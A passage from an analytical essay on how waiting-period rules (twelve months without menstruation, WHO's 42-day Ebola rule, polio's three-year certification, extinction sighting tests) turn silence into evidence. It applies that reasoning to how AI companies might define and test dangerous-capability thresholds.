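Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of these women are in a temporary shutdown. Each sign has a 90% chance of appearing in them and a 10% chance in the rest, so each is false in 26% of the women overall. If the errors were independent, both signs would be false in about 7% of the women, but here both are false in 17%. A doctor who required both signs to declare menopause, and assumed independent errors, would be wrong more than twice as often as she expected. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes the same loss of accuracy when vets require two positive results.

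Tamoxifen probably has the opposite effect. It makes bleeding history more likely to falsely indicate menopause and FSH less likely to, so the two tests disagree more often than independent tests would. Poor agreement between two tests, as in B-47, therefore doesn't prove that they are independent. It helps to remove the shared cause before testing, where possible. ESHRE has doctors rule out pregnancy before diagnosing POI, and says that some women may need to stop hormonal contraception first, since it can affect both signs.

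## Is the rule a definition of menopause or evidence for it?

A 50-year-old woman goes twelve months without a period, and her doctor tells her she has reached menopause. She bleeds in month fourteen. The doctor finds no disease, and blood tests suggest she has ovulated. Whether the doctor made a mistake depends on what "menopause" means.

If menopause is just a year without bleeding, the doctor was right. The woman met that condition in month twelve, and nothing that happens later can change that, although we would have to say that she reached menopause and then came back from it. If menopause is a permanent change in the ovaries, the missing periods were only evidence of it, and the doctor drew a reasonable but false conclusion. The one-in-ten error rate in the diary study makes sense only if the rule is evidence, because if it were the definition, every woman who met it would have reached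 menopause.

### How doctors use the word

Medical usage is mixed. Unbound Medicine's *Menopause*, an entry in a clinical reference work, equates natural menopause with twelve months without a period. But it adds that the condition results from a loss of ovarian activity, which counting months doesn't measure directly. Mayo Clinic distinguishes the definition from the diagnosis. It says menopause is when periods stop for good, and doctors diagnose it after 12 months without one. The World Health Organization group described by Ambikairajah and colleagues made the same distinction. It defined natural menopause as the permanent end of menstruation through loss of follicular activity, and added that menopause is "deemed to have occurred" after a year without periods.

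Other specialists leave bleeding out of the definition. According to *Advances in diagnosis and treatment of perimenopausal syndrome*, menopause is essentially ovarian failure, whether or not a woman menstruates. Monash University's *Review highlights menopause research gaps and calls for a new definition* reports a proposal to define menopause as the "final cessation of ovarian function". A woman who has a hysterectomy at 42 has certainly had her last period, but her ovaries may work for years, so she is past menopause by Mayo's definition but not by the one Monash reports.

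Whether the rule is a definition or evidence also affects the date of menopause. If the year without bleeding is evidence, menopause happened at the last period, where STRAW+10 puts it, but if that year defines menopause, it happens when the year is complete. Health Progress, an American health care journal, uses the word for the day one year after the last cycle, and *Age at Natural Menopause in Women Living with HIV* calculates age at menopause in the same way. Comparing its average with one from a study that dates menopause to the last period introduces a one-year difference that comes only from the choice of date.

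### Bridgman and the case for a definition

The best-known argument for treating a measurement as a definition comes from physics. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) argued that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations we use to measure it. On this view, the length of a house lot is whatever we get by laying a rod along it end to end and counting. If we measure a distance another way, such as by timing a beam of light, then strictly speaking we have a second concept that needs its own name.

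Bridgman had Einstein's work in mind. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, without asking how anyone would find out. When Einstein asked, he found that whether the events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought physicists could have avoided the shock if they had tied simultaneity to a procedure from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) also describes a practical reason for his view. His own experiments reached pressures at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had to keep inventing new ways to measure pressure.

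This kind of definition is attractive for menopause because nobody has to make claims about ovaries they can't examine. But researchers also use other procedures. *Muscle and bone mass in middle-aged women* counted a woman as postmenopausal after six months without bleeding if her FSH was above 30 IU/L, or after three months if it was above 39. A woman with FSH above 130 counted even if she still bled occasionally. Those researchers would call a woman postmenopausal if her last period was four months ago and her FSH was 45, but a doctor using the one-year rule would not. On Bridgman's view, the researchers and the doctor don't disagree, because they are using two different concepts with the same name.

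The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this would break science into an endless number of concepts, when one of its aims is a simple and unified account of the world. Bridgman did allow two procedures to share a name if they gave the same results wherever both could be used, but he regarded this as a convenience.

Donald Gillies raised a more damaging objection, that if a measurement defines its concept, nobody can ask whether the measurement is valid. A woman who bleeds in month fourteen could then never be evidence against the one-year rule. Nor could anyone argue that a twelve-month window is more accurate than a six-month one, since each would define its own kind of menopause and detect it perfectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his equation of meanings with operations went too far when taken out of context. It is still useful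 to ask, as he did, how anyone would check a claim, but the check doesn't have to be the claim's whole meaning.

### Carnap's burnt match

Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, looked for a looser link between a word and its test, using "soluble" as his example. Suppose we define a thing as soluble in water if it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water. A wooden match that burned up yesterday and never touched water never failed to dissolve, so the definition wrongly makes it soluble.

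Carnap's solution was a *reduction sentence*, which gives a word a meaning only where someone has carried out the test. For example, if a thing is put in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This leaves open whether the burnt match was soluble. Carnap called such cases the word's region of indeterminateness.

A woman who has had a hysterectomy is much like the match, because a year without bleeding can't show whether a woman without a womb is past menopause. A reduction sentence for menopause would start with the exclusions: *if* a woman has a womb, is not pregnant and takes no hormones that alter bleeding, *then* she is past menopause if and only if she has gone twelve months without a period. This sentence does not determine whether a woman without a womb is past menopause.

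Carnap thought that further laws could shrink the region of indeterminateness. For example, other pieces of wood don't dissolve, so we can conclude that the match was not soluble either. He noted that people discover such laws in cases where the word already has a meaning, then decide to extend them to cases where it had none. Doctors have done much the same with FSH. They learned how it behaves around menopause from women whose bleeding they could observe, then decided to apply cutoffs to women who don't bleed.

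One reduction sentence of this if-and-only-if form is a convention about how to use a word, with no factual content. Two separate ones can make a factual claim. For women who pass the exclusions, we might adopt both of these:

- If a woman goes twelve months without a period, her ovaries have stopped for good.
- If a woman later ovulates and has a period, her ovaries had not stopped for good.

Together they imply that no such woman ever ovulates and has a period after a twelve-month gap. The woman in month fourteen is a counterexample, so at least one of the sentences is false. A returning period is much better evidence than a missing one, so the obvious fix is to add "probably" to the twelve-month sentence. Carnap's argument therefore lets the doctor say that the verdict was mistaken. Its main weakness for medicine is that its sentences allow no exceptions, so they can't describe a sign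 that is right nine times out of ten.

### Checking a sign without a standard

If the rule is evidence, researchers have to check how good it is without seeing the hidden state. Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as anxiety, and in 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an answer, called *construct validity*. Researchers work out what else should be true if a test measures the trait, then check whether it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, a measurement is valid if it fits with the other aspects of the concept's meaning. If a year without bleeding indicates that the ovaries have stopped, women who reach that mark should also have high FSH and low estradiol, lose bone faster and stop conceiving.

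When a prediction fails, the fault could lie in the test, in the theory or in whatever the researchers compared the test with. The poor agreement between bleeding and hormone levels in the B-47 trial could have had any of these causes. Agreement between two measures is not enough to validate a test either, unless there is some reason to think that they measure the same thing. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37.

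Early thermometers posed the problem in a purer form. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, a physicist needs to know the true temperature, and for that he needs a thermometer he can already trust. Hasok Chang, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on operationalism, described how scientists got out of this circle in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he preferred those. Chang accepts that such a test cannot prove an instrument right, since consistent instruments can all be wrong in the same way. He argues that scientists instead make progress in rounds, using a rough standard to build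 a better one that then corrects the first.

We can apply Regnault's demand to the one-year rule. If the woman in month fourteen now goes another twelve months without bleeding, her doctor will apply the rule again and get a different date for her final period. She can have only one final period, so the two results conflict, and we can tell this without knowing anything about her ovaries. In the diary figures, the rule is open to this kind of conflict much less often with a twelve-month window than with a six-month one. That is a reason to prefer twelve months that doesn't depend on any outside standard, but it can't prove that the ovaries have stopped in the women who never bleed again.

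### Is there a step at the last period?

Even good evidence might be evidence of something that has no clear boundary. The ovaries decline over decades, and if everything else in the body changed just as gradually, any line between "before" and "after" would be a convention.

Pridham, Hayut and colleagues (2025) argued in *Dynamics of menopause from deconvolution of millions of lab tests* that menopause has a boundary. They analyzed more than 300 million lab tests from over a million women, using data from NHANES, a long-running American health survey, and Clalit, an insurer that covers about half of Israel's population. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in October 2026.

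Most medical records do not include the date of a woman's last period. If researchers simply average test results by age, the figure for age 50 mixes women who stopped bleeding at 44 with women who will stop at 55, and a sudden change in each woman turns into a gentle slope in the average. Suppose *f*(*t*) is the typical test result *t* years after the last period (negative *t* means before it), and *p*(*m*) is the share of women whose last period comes at age *m*. The average at age *a* is then

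average(*a*) = Σ *p*(*m*) × *f*(*a* − *m*), summed over all ages *m*

The researchers worked backwards to *f* from the averages and the spread of menopause ages. The result is a typical curve for the whole group, and it does not show when any particular woman had her last period.

Cassella's *Bones, Liver, And Blood Fats All Shift Abruptly at Menopause* (2026) reports that 52 of the 90 tests in the published American data shifted abruptly at the last period. The preprint had counted 56. The largest shifts were in sex hormones, followed by bone, and there were others in liver function, kidney function and blood fats. Tests with only a weak known link to estrogen, such as free thyroid hormones, showed no abrupt shift. When the researchers ran the same calculation on men's results, as if men had a menopause at around 50, they found no jumps, which counts against ordinary aging as the explanation.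 The shifts were also smaller in women on hormone therapy, and the biggest ones shrank the most. This fits with estrogen loss as the cause, although ynet Global's *Menopause triggers sudden changes throughout the body, Israeli study finds* (2026) notes that observational data cannot show that the treatment caused the difference.

#### How much does this support the rule?

This is large-scale evidence of construct validity. If a year without bleeding had little to do with the rest of the body, sorting women by it would not separate them on dozens of other tests. But this is not an independent check of the twelve-month rule, because Pridham and colleagues mainly used that rule to decide which American women were past menopause.

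Sorting the women by menstrual status could also make a steep but gradual change look like a sudden jump. The researchers had to estimate when women who were still having periods would have their last one. Errors in those estimates blur the data for the years before the last period, but they cannot move a woman from one group to the other, so the blurring ends exactly where the jump appears. The comparison with men cannot reveal this problem, because the men were not sorted by menstrual status.

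The Israeli records avoid this problem because they contain no menstrual information, and their jumps closely matched the American ones in size (a correlation of 0.90). However, the model for those records fitted separate lines before and after the last period, so a rapid change over a year or two might appear as a jump there too. The American curves for FSH and estradiol, at least, agreed with an earlier study that followed individual women for years.

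There is good evidence of a rapid change around the last period, but it is less clear that the change is instantaneous. The researchers ranked the American jumps by the size of the change over three years, and a change that takes three years looks abrupt on a chart covering fifty years of a woman's life.

The jumps are also averages, and individual women overlap so much that a doctor can't use tests like these to tell whether a patient has had her last period. Ferritin, a measure of stored iron, rises by 0.6 standard deviations. If readings before and after follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen woman just past her last period will have a higher reading than one just before it only about two times in three. Even for the largest jump in the study, 1.3 standard deviations, the two readings would be in the expected order only about four times in five.

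The abrupt change comes at the last period, and doctors date menopause from that point. Nothing in the study makes month twelve special. Doctors chose the length of the wait to make errors acceptably rare, so the rule uses a conventional window to find what may well be a real, abrupt change.

#### The slope before the step

Some hormones start to change much earlier. Pridham and colleagues found that AMH begins to fall faster about 15 years before the last period, FSH begins to rise faster about 14 years before it, and estradiol begins to drop about 12 years before it. For FSH and estradiol, this is about seven years earlier than previous studies had found.

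Outside experts disagreed about how useful these results are. Mia Schaumberg, an Australian physiologist whom Cassella quotes, said that they might allow earlier prediction of the changes at menopause. Ludwig Kiesel, a gynecologist in Münster, was one of the German-speaking specialists who commented in *Menopause verändert womöglich abrupt Lebensvorgänge* (Kiesel, Hadji and colleagues, 2026). He said that researchers had known about early hormone changes for years and that the new results do not turn them into markers for routine care. Kiesel's argument is stronger, because an average that starts to change 15 years before menopause does not predict when a particular woman will reach it.

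Kiesel found sudden shifts in laboratory values plausible, but warned against equating them with symptoms, which come on gradually. Martha Hickey, a professor of obstetrics and gynecology in Melbourne, objected to the researchers' phrase "physiological cliff" because it suggests a dramatic physical and mental decline that the study does not show. The study's data on illness support her objection to some extent. Most conditions became more common at a faster rate after the last period, without a jump at that point. The prevalence of osteoporosis rose about ten times as fast as before. In the first year after menopause, 19% of women had high depression scores, compared with an average of 11% over the following 24 years.

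Whether menopause has a sharp boundary therefore depends on what we measure. The supply of eggs has none. Uri Alon, who led the research, describes the supply in a Weizmann Institute book chapter, *Menopause*, as declining exponentially, with the decline speeding up at about age 35. This smooth decline seems to lead to a rapid change in blood chemistry, which in turn shows up as a bend in disease rates.

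### What this asks of an AI threshold

A company that sets a capability threshold could mean that something changes abruptly at that level. Smooth progress in AI would not rule this out, since a smooth loss of eggs can end in a rapid change. But the company would need evidence like Pridham's, with several kinds of measurement shifting at the same point and a comparison group in which they don't. For the biological threshold, novices' success at laboratory tasks would have to rise sharply from one model to the next, along with separate measures such as expert judgments of the model's advice, while novices without the model showed no such rise. OpenAI describes its High level as meaningful help to a novice, which does not imply an abrupt change, because help can increase a little at a time.

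Without such evidence, the company should admit that the line is a convention, like a speed limit. Driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 65 miles an hour, but the limit is useful because everyone can tell when a driver has broken it, and people can argue about whether it is too high. A threshold that depends on a word like "severe" doesn't mark any known abrupt change, and it is too vague to serve as a convention.

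Companies also need to say whether their test scores define the threshold or are evidence about it. If a threshold is a score on the company's own tests, a model below that score has not crossed it, no matter what people later do with the model. If the scores are evidence, the company can be wrong, and it should be able to say in advance what would prove it wrong. OpenAI treats its indicative thresholds as evidence, since a committee weighs them alongside everything else. Anthropic must also see the danger as separate from its test results, because it writes of a "zone of ambiguity" in which the results can neither establish nor rule out that a model has crossed the line.

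## How long should a waiting period be?

The right waiting period depends mainly on how often the signal would appear if nothing had changed. Three months without a period is strong evidence of a change in a woman who used to bleed every four weeks, but weak evidence in one whose periods already come three months apart. The right length also depends on how harmful a delay or a mistake would be. With a few simplifying assumptions, we can calculate the best wait from these factors.

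### What a silence is worth

Suppose 1,000 women have each just had a period, and for half of them it was the last. Nobody knows which half. Among the 500 who will bleed again, the chance of a period is the same in every month, and the average wait for the next one is three months. About 1.8% of these women, or 9 of them, will go a full year without bleeding. After twelve months, the women who have not bled are the 500 who reached menopause and these 9, so the chance that any one of them has reached menopause is 500 in 509, or 98.2%.

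To put this generally, let *p* be the probability, before the wait begins, that the hidden state has already changed. Let *S*(*w*) be the chance of silence for a time *w* if it has not. If the state has changed, silence is certain. Bayes' rule then gives

probability of change after silence = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*S*(*w*))

When the signal is equally likely in every month and the mean gap is *m*, the chance of silence shrinks exponentially:

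*S*(*w*) = exp(−*w*/*m*)

If the mean gap between periods is three months, the chance of going twelve months without one is exp(−4), the 1.8% above. If the mean gap is six months, that chance rises to exp(−2), or 13.5%, and the probability of menopause after a year without periods falls to 88.1%. Doubling the mean gap therefore makes the error rate more than six times as high. The old diary figures on natural menopause would fit a mean gap of roughly two and a half to five months.

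The starting probability also matters. If only one woman in five had already had her last period, which is more like the situation at 45, a year without a period would raise that probability to 93.2% instead of 98.2%, assuming three-month gaps between periods.

These figures assume that periods come at a constant rate, but during the menopausal transition the gaps between periods tend to lengthen as the last one approaches. A woman who has gone eight months without bleeding may just have long gaps between periods, so another four months without bleeding are weaker evidence that her periods have ended than the first four were.

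They also assume that someone notices every signal. If observers catch only a share *d* of the signals, at random, the mean gap between the ones they see is *m*/*d*. Missing half of the signals turns a three-month mean gap into a six-month one and lowers the 98.2% to 88.1%. After a hysterectomy, *d* is zero, so the absence of periods is no evidence of menopause, however long it lasts. Similarly, when tests of an AI model find no dangerous ability, the result is no evidence that the ability is absent if the testers could not have drawn it out.

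Finally, there must be no signals after the change. If a woman past menopause bleeds for some other reason and mistakes it for a period, she restarts the one-year count unnecessarily. This error delays a correct declaration, whereas a missed signal can lead to a false one.

### The cheapest wait

A high probability is not enough to choose a window, because a longer wait always gives a higher one. We also need to know what waiting costs. Let *L* be the cost of each month of delay after the state has changed, and *F* the cost of a false declaration. The expected cost of a window *w* is

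*C*(*w*) = *pLw* + (1 − *p*)*F*·exp(−*w*/*m*)

The first term is the cost of delay, which arises only if the state has already changed. The second is the cost of a false declaration, which happens only if the state has not changed and the signal stays away for the whole window anyway. As *w* grows, the first term rises steadily and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where a little more waiting costs exactly as much as it saves:

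*pL* = (1 − *p*)(*F*/*m*)·exp(−*w*/*m*)

Solving for *w* gives the best window:

*w*\* = *m*·ln[(1 − *p*)*F*/(*pLm*)]

A 51-year-old woman is waiting to stop contraception. The nuisance of one unnecessary month of it counts as 1 unit, so *L* = 1. She would accept 100 such months to avoid stopping too early, so *F* = 100. With even odds at the start and a mean gap of three months, her best wait is 3 × ln(100/3), or about 10.5 months.

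| Wait (months) | Expected cost of delay | Expected cost of a false declaration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| 10.5 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 6.9 |
| 24 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |

Waiting twelve months is almost as good as waiting the optimal time. The curve is flat near its lowest point and much steeper on the short side than on the long side, so someone unsure of the numbers should round up. This is a reasonable defense of a round figure like a year, although the 100 is invented and another woman might choose a very different number.

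The best wait grows slowly as a false declaration becomes more harmful, because it depends on the logarithm of that harm. If a false declaration were ten times as harmful, the best wait would grow from 10.5 months to 17.4. Doubling the mean gap to six months would lengthen it almost as much, to 16.9.

At the best window, the odds that nothing has changed are *Lm*/*F*, whatever the starting probability *p*. Here they are 3 to 100, so this woman stops when she is about 97% sure. A woman with a lower *p* needs the same certainty but has to wait longer to reach it.

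This partly fits the British advice that women under 50 should wait two years instead of one before stopping contraception. For a woman of 44, we might lower *p* to 0.2 and double *F*, since she is more likely to conceive. Her best wait is then 16.8 months. It reaches two years only if we also assume longer gaps. With a mean gap of five months, for example, it is 25 months.

#### When the best wait is zero

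If the bracketed term in the formula is 1 or less, its logarithm is zero or negative and the best window is zero. In the example, this happens when a woman considers a false declaration no worse than three months of delay. She would then do best to stop contraception straight away.

The best wait can also be zero when signals are very rare. With the other numbers unchanged, the best wait grows with the mean gap until both are about 37 months. It then shrinks, and is zero at a mean gap of 100 months. When gaps are that long, she learns so slowly from silence that the information isn't worth the delay.

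But even with a best window of zero, her probability of menopause is still only 50%. The formula assumes that she must declare menopause at some point, and she may have a better option. Her average loss would be 50 units if she declared at once, but about 24 if she continued with contraception until 55, when the British advice lets most women stop anyway. When a signal is this rare, a default that needs no declaration can be better than any waiting rule.

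The formula also treats *L* as constant. If each month of delay did more harm than the last, as it might for an AI company whose models keep improving, the best wait would be shorter.

### Ebola and the 42-day rule

The World Health Organization (WHO) considers an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, if health workers are actively looking for them. WHO's *Are the Ebola outbreaks in Nigeria and Senegal over?* (2014) explains that 42 days is twice the maximum incubation period (the time between infection and illness), which it takes to be 21 days. *A review of epidemiological parameters from Ebola outbreaks* gives an average incubation period of only 9 to 12 days for the West African epidemic that began in 2014.

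Anyone whom the last patient infected should therefore fall ill within three weeks. The second three weeks allow for an unnoticed case. If the last patient infected someone who never came to a clinic, and that person infected someone else, the next illness has a good chance of appearing before day 42. Incubation periods also suit a waiting rule because, unlike the exponential gaps above, they have an approximate upper limit. In the West African studies that WHO relied on, the incubation period was at most 21 days in 95% of cases and at most 42 days in 98%. The remaining 2% matter little when the last patient exposed only a few people.

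#### Liberia

Liberia buried its last known Ebola patient on March 28, 2015, and WHO declared the country free of transmission 42 days later, on May 9. The United Nations records a new case on June 29, 93 days after the burial and more than twice the 42-day waiting period.

The virus came back again that November. WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero* (2016) announced the end of that flare-up on January 14 and warned that more were likely. AP's *New Ebola case confirmed in Liberia* reported another case after that declaration too.

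By January 2016, investigators had identified ten Ebola flare-ups in West Africa that were not part of the original chains of infection. WHO thought they probably came from survivors, because the virus could remain in the semen of a small number of men for as long as a year. That estimate turned out to be too short. *Viral RNA persistence and long-term consequences following acute infection*, a review of such cases, describes a 2021 outbreak in Guinea whose virus was almost identical to that of the 2014–2016 epidemic. The likely source was a survivor who had carried it for about six years.

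The incubation period determines how long an active chain of infections can go unnoticed, but not how long the virus can persist in someone who has recovered. So the 42-day rule worked fairly well as a test for ongoing transmission but did not test for persistent virus, which can take much longer to show itself. WHO could still say that its May declaration was correct, since it was about transmission between patients, but a Liberian who took it as a promise that Ebola was gone would have been wrong.

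No practical waiting period would have covered Guinea, because six years of emergency measures would be a far greater burden than the small outbreaks they prevented. WHO kept the 42 days and asked the three countries to maintain surveillance, care for survivors and test them for lingering virus.

#### Too long or too short?

WHO bases its window on biology and doesn't account for the harm of declaring an epidemic over too early or too late. *An exact method for quantifying the reliability of end-of-epidemic declarations* describes how an early declaration can undo what quarantines achieved, while a late one hurts farming, trade and tourism. It cites an estimate that South Korea waited at least a week longer than necessary to declare the end of its epidemic of MERS, another viral disease.

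Some modelers want to replace the fixed wait with a calculated risk. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* sets out this approach, in which a government decides how large a chance of further cases it will accept and declares the outbreak over when the estimated chance falls below that level. Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, applied the idea to two outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Their model combines the dates of the recorded cases with how many people each patient tends to infect and how long a new case takes to appear, and averages over the possible ways the cases could have infected one another.

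| Outbreak | Recorded cases | Estimated risk of further cases when officials declared it over | How much earlier a 1% risk limit would have allowed the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likati, 2017 | 8 | 0.12% | 12 days |
| Équateur, 2020 | 130 | 0.01% | 23 days |

By these figures, 42 days is too long, but Djaafara, Imai and colleagues concluded in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (2020) that it is too short. They tested the rule on simulated outbreaks and found it too sensitive to unreported cases. They suggested a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient fell ill, followed by 90 days of extra surveillance.

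The two proposals are closer than they look, because WHO counts from the last patient's recovery or death, while Djaafara and colleagues count from that patient's first symptoms. Counting from first symptoms, officials declared the Likati outbreak over on day 52 and the Équateur outbreak over on day 67. A 63-day rule would have ended the Likati outbreak officially 11 days later and the Équateur outbreak 4 days earlier.

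The remaining disagreement is mostly about detection. If health workers find nearly every case, Hart and colleagues have the better argument, and people lived under restrictions for two or three weeks longer than they needed to. If many cases go unreported, 42 days without a reported case is weaker evidence than it seems. *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* makes the same criticism of the fixed wait, which is equally long however good the reporting is. The risks of 0.12% and 0.01% also hold only under the model's assumptions, which make a relapse in a survivor years later practically impossible.

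The extra 90 days seem the most useful part of the proposal from Djaafara and colleagues. Liberia's case in June 2015 would have fallen within that period. The extra time also lets a country lift the expensive measures early and keep the cheap ones for longer.

#### When does the clock start?

In 2026, Uganda and WHO both used a 42-day waiting period to declare Uganda's Ebola outbreak over, but they started counting on different days. Uganda had confirmed 20 cases, 15 of them in people who caught the virus in neighboring Congo. The health minister declared the country free of Ebola on July 28, counting from June 16, when the last Ugandan patient left the hospital, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Uganda declares end to Ebola outbreak short of waiting period guidelines*. WHO counted from the later discharge of a Congolese patient and declared the outbreak over on August 27, as Xinhua's *WHO,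 Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026) reported.

The ministry argued that its outbreak was unlike the ones behind the 42-day policy. Its statement, quoted in ABC News' *Uganda declares itself free of Ebola after last patient was discharged* (2026), said the outbreak arose from "a fully documented importation event". It had quarantined all known contacts, who had completed 21 days without falling ill. This kind of argument is sensible, since a period without new cases is better evidence that an outbreak is over when contacts have been traced well, but it doesn't justify ignoring a patient because of his nationality.

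How much this mattered depends on when the Congolese patient was discharged, and news reports give different dates. The Jerusalem Post gave June 22, which would make the minister only six days early. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) gave July 16, which fits WHO's count exactly. If the July date is right, the minister spoke 12 days after the discharge. WHO treats health workers who look after Ebola patients as contacts for 21 days, so the staff who had cared for this patient could not all have finished their monitoring. Uganda recorded no further cases before WHO's declaration, but that could have been luck.

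### Polio and the three-year rule

A region can be certified free of polio only if at least three years have passed since anyone last found wild poliovirus there, with surveillance sensitive enough to meet a set standard (Kew, Cochi and colleagues, 2014, *Possible Eradication of Wild Poliovirus Type 3*).

It takes so long because the usual signal is paralysis, and most infected people never become paralyzed. *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations* gives the rate as about 1 in 200 infections for type 1 of the virus, 1 in 1,000 for type 3 and 1 in 2,000 for type 2. The virus can therefore infect many people without being noticed. At the type 1 rate, the chance that 600 infections in a row cause no paralysis is (199/200)^600, or about 5%. For type 2, it would take about 6,000 infections to reach the same 5%.

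The three years come from the Americas, which were certified in 1994. According to *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling*, the region's officials relied on a statistical analysis of their surveillance records. A separate mathematical model supported the decision by showing that three years without a case gave 95% confidence that the virus was gone, assuming every paralyzed patient was detected.

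Later models refined this number. *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* (Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, 2015) notes that the simple early models gave a wait of three to four years. *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* reports that models of real places, such as northern India and Tajikistan, gave waits of six months to three years for the same 95% confidence. The wait depended on how many people were immune and on the type of virus. This range also assumes that surveillance finds every paralyzed patient, and the wait is longer if it doesn't.

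#### Borno

In 2016, almost two years after Nigeria's previous case, health workers found wild poliovirus in the northeastern state of Borno. Many people had hoped that the virus was gone from Africa. The virus found in Borno probably descended from a strain last detected there in 2013, so it had probably been spreading unseen for about three years. Fighting had kept vaccinators and surveillance teams out of parts of the state. Wild polioviruses had also reappeared in Sudan and Chad after years without detection.

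Nigeria had not yet completed three years without a case, so the three-year rule did not technically fail there. It would have failed if someone had applied it to Borno's strain alone, and the requirement for good surveillance would have been the only protection.

*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* estimates that between 2014 and 2016, Nigeria's combined surveillance of patients and sewage had only a 5–9% chance per month of detecting an infection. If we treat the months as independent, a virus that was still circulating had a 10–29% chance of going undetected for two years and a 3–16% chance for three. If we start from even odds that the virus was gone, three years without a detection would give 86–97% confidence that it was, and reaching 95% would take 32–58 months.

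Even this is too generous for Borno, because a national average hides the places where nobody was looking. Survival there is also linked to poor detection, since the virus lasts longest where vaccinators cannot go, and surveillance teams usually cannot reach those places either. Months without a detection in such a place are therefore only weak evidence that the virus is gone, and gaining access would help more than waiting longer.

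Officials have sometimes waited much longer than the minimum. The last known type 3 poliovirus dates from 2012, and the global commission certified its eradication in 2019. *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* reports that this decision was supported by models of Borno and neighboring Yobe, which had been among the last places with type 3.

Polio can also return to a region after it has been correctly declared polio-free. Europe, certified in 2002, had an outbreak in 2010 from an imported virus, and the Western Pacific had one in 2011. Kew and colleagues report that both regions brought their outbreaks under control. Natural menopause cannot reverse in a comparable way, because ovaries do not acquire new follicles from elsewhere. When a state can reverse, certification only shows that it held at the end of the waiting period, so monitoring has to continue.

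### Extinction and Solow's sighting test

Biologists face the same problem when a species is no longer seen. They have to infer extinction from the lack of sightings because the death of the last individual is "essentially unobservable" (Smith and Solow, *Missing and presumed lost*).

One approach is a fixed waiting period. Baker (2008), in *So many seals, so little time*, writes that CITES and IUCN, the international bodies for wildlife trade and conservation, set it at 50 years without a sighting. The last authoritative sighting of the Caribbean monk seal was in 1952, so it met this condition in 2002. The same 50 years would apply to a bird that people used to see every week and to a snail they found once a decade.

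In 1993 the statistician Andrew Solow proposed a test that takes the window from the species' own record. According to *Inferring species extinction from sighting data*, it assumes that while the species survives, sightings are spread evenly over time. If a record covers *T* years and the species is still alive, each sighting is equally likely to fall anywhere in those years. The chance that all *n* sightings fall within the first *t* years is then

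(*t*/*T*)^*n*

Suppose people see a bird species eight times in the first 30 years of a 50-year record and never afterwards. If the species still existed, the chance that all eight sightings would fall in those 30 years would be (30/50)^8, or 1.7%. With only four sightings, the chance would be 13%, so the same 20 years without a sighting would be much weaker evidence of extinction. The chance would fall to 5% after about 14 years without a sighting for the species seen eight times, and after about 33 years for the one seen four times.

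Solow applied the test to the monk seal and got 0.053. This is the chance of going so long without a sighting if the seal was still alive and people were as likely to see it as before, not the chance that it was still alive. To calculate the probability of extinction, we need a starting probability, as in the menopause example. Solow also gave a Bayesian version of the test that uses one.

The test's weakest assumption is that sightings are spread evenly over time. A species usually becomes rarer before it goes extinct, so sightings thin out while some animals are still alive. Researchers who assume the old rate will then conclude too soon that the species is extinct. Solow later published a version in which the sighting rate declines over time, and other researchers have allowed for changes in how hard people search.

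Nobody found a live specimen or a fresh shell of one Seychelles snail for 17 years after 1997. According to *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach*, even exhaustive surveys aimed at this species in 2005 and 2006 found nothing, yet it reappeared in 2014. The 50-year rule would have prevented a premature declaration of extinction, but it would also have delayed the declaration until 2047 for a species that really had died out in 1997.

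False sightings cause the opposite problem. A single mistaken report of an extinct bird restarts the waiting period, and enthusiasts may keep reporting a famous species for decades. *Inferring extinction in North American and Hawaiian birds* reanalyzed 52 birds that are presumed extinct or whose status is disputed. An earlier analysis of the same birds used physical evidence, such as museum specimens and clear photographs, and sometimes reports that experts considered well documented, but excluded controversial sightings. The reanalysis gave each sighting a reliability score, so that a doubtful report could count, but less than a specimen.

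## What would have to stop happening when an AI crosses a threshold?

Bleeding stops at menopause because the ovaries have lost a function. A dangerous capability is a function that a model gains, so a year without any sign of it suggests that the model has not crossed the threshold. If testers repeatedly asked a model to break into a well-defended computer system and it failed every time for a year, they would conclude that it probably hadn't become dangerous.

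An AI crossing a dangerous capability threshold is more like a girl's first period than a woman's last. A first period marks the start of a function, and nobody has to wait a year to be sure that it has happened. Similarly, one successful break-in proves that a model is capable of breaking in, provided that nobody helped and the model wasn't lucky or copying a known answer.

### Why failures never settle the question

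Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a model has some dangerous ability. Let *q* be the chance that a single attempt would bring the ability out if the model has it. If the attempts are independent, then after *n* failures in a row

probability of the ability = *p*(1 − *q*)^*n* / (*p*(1 − *q*)^*n* + 1 − *p*)

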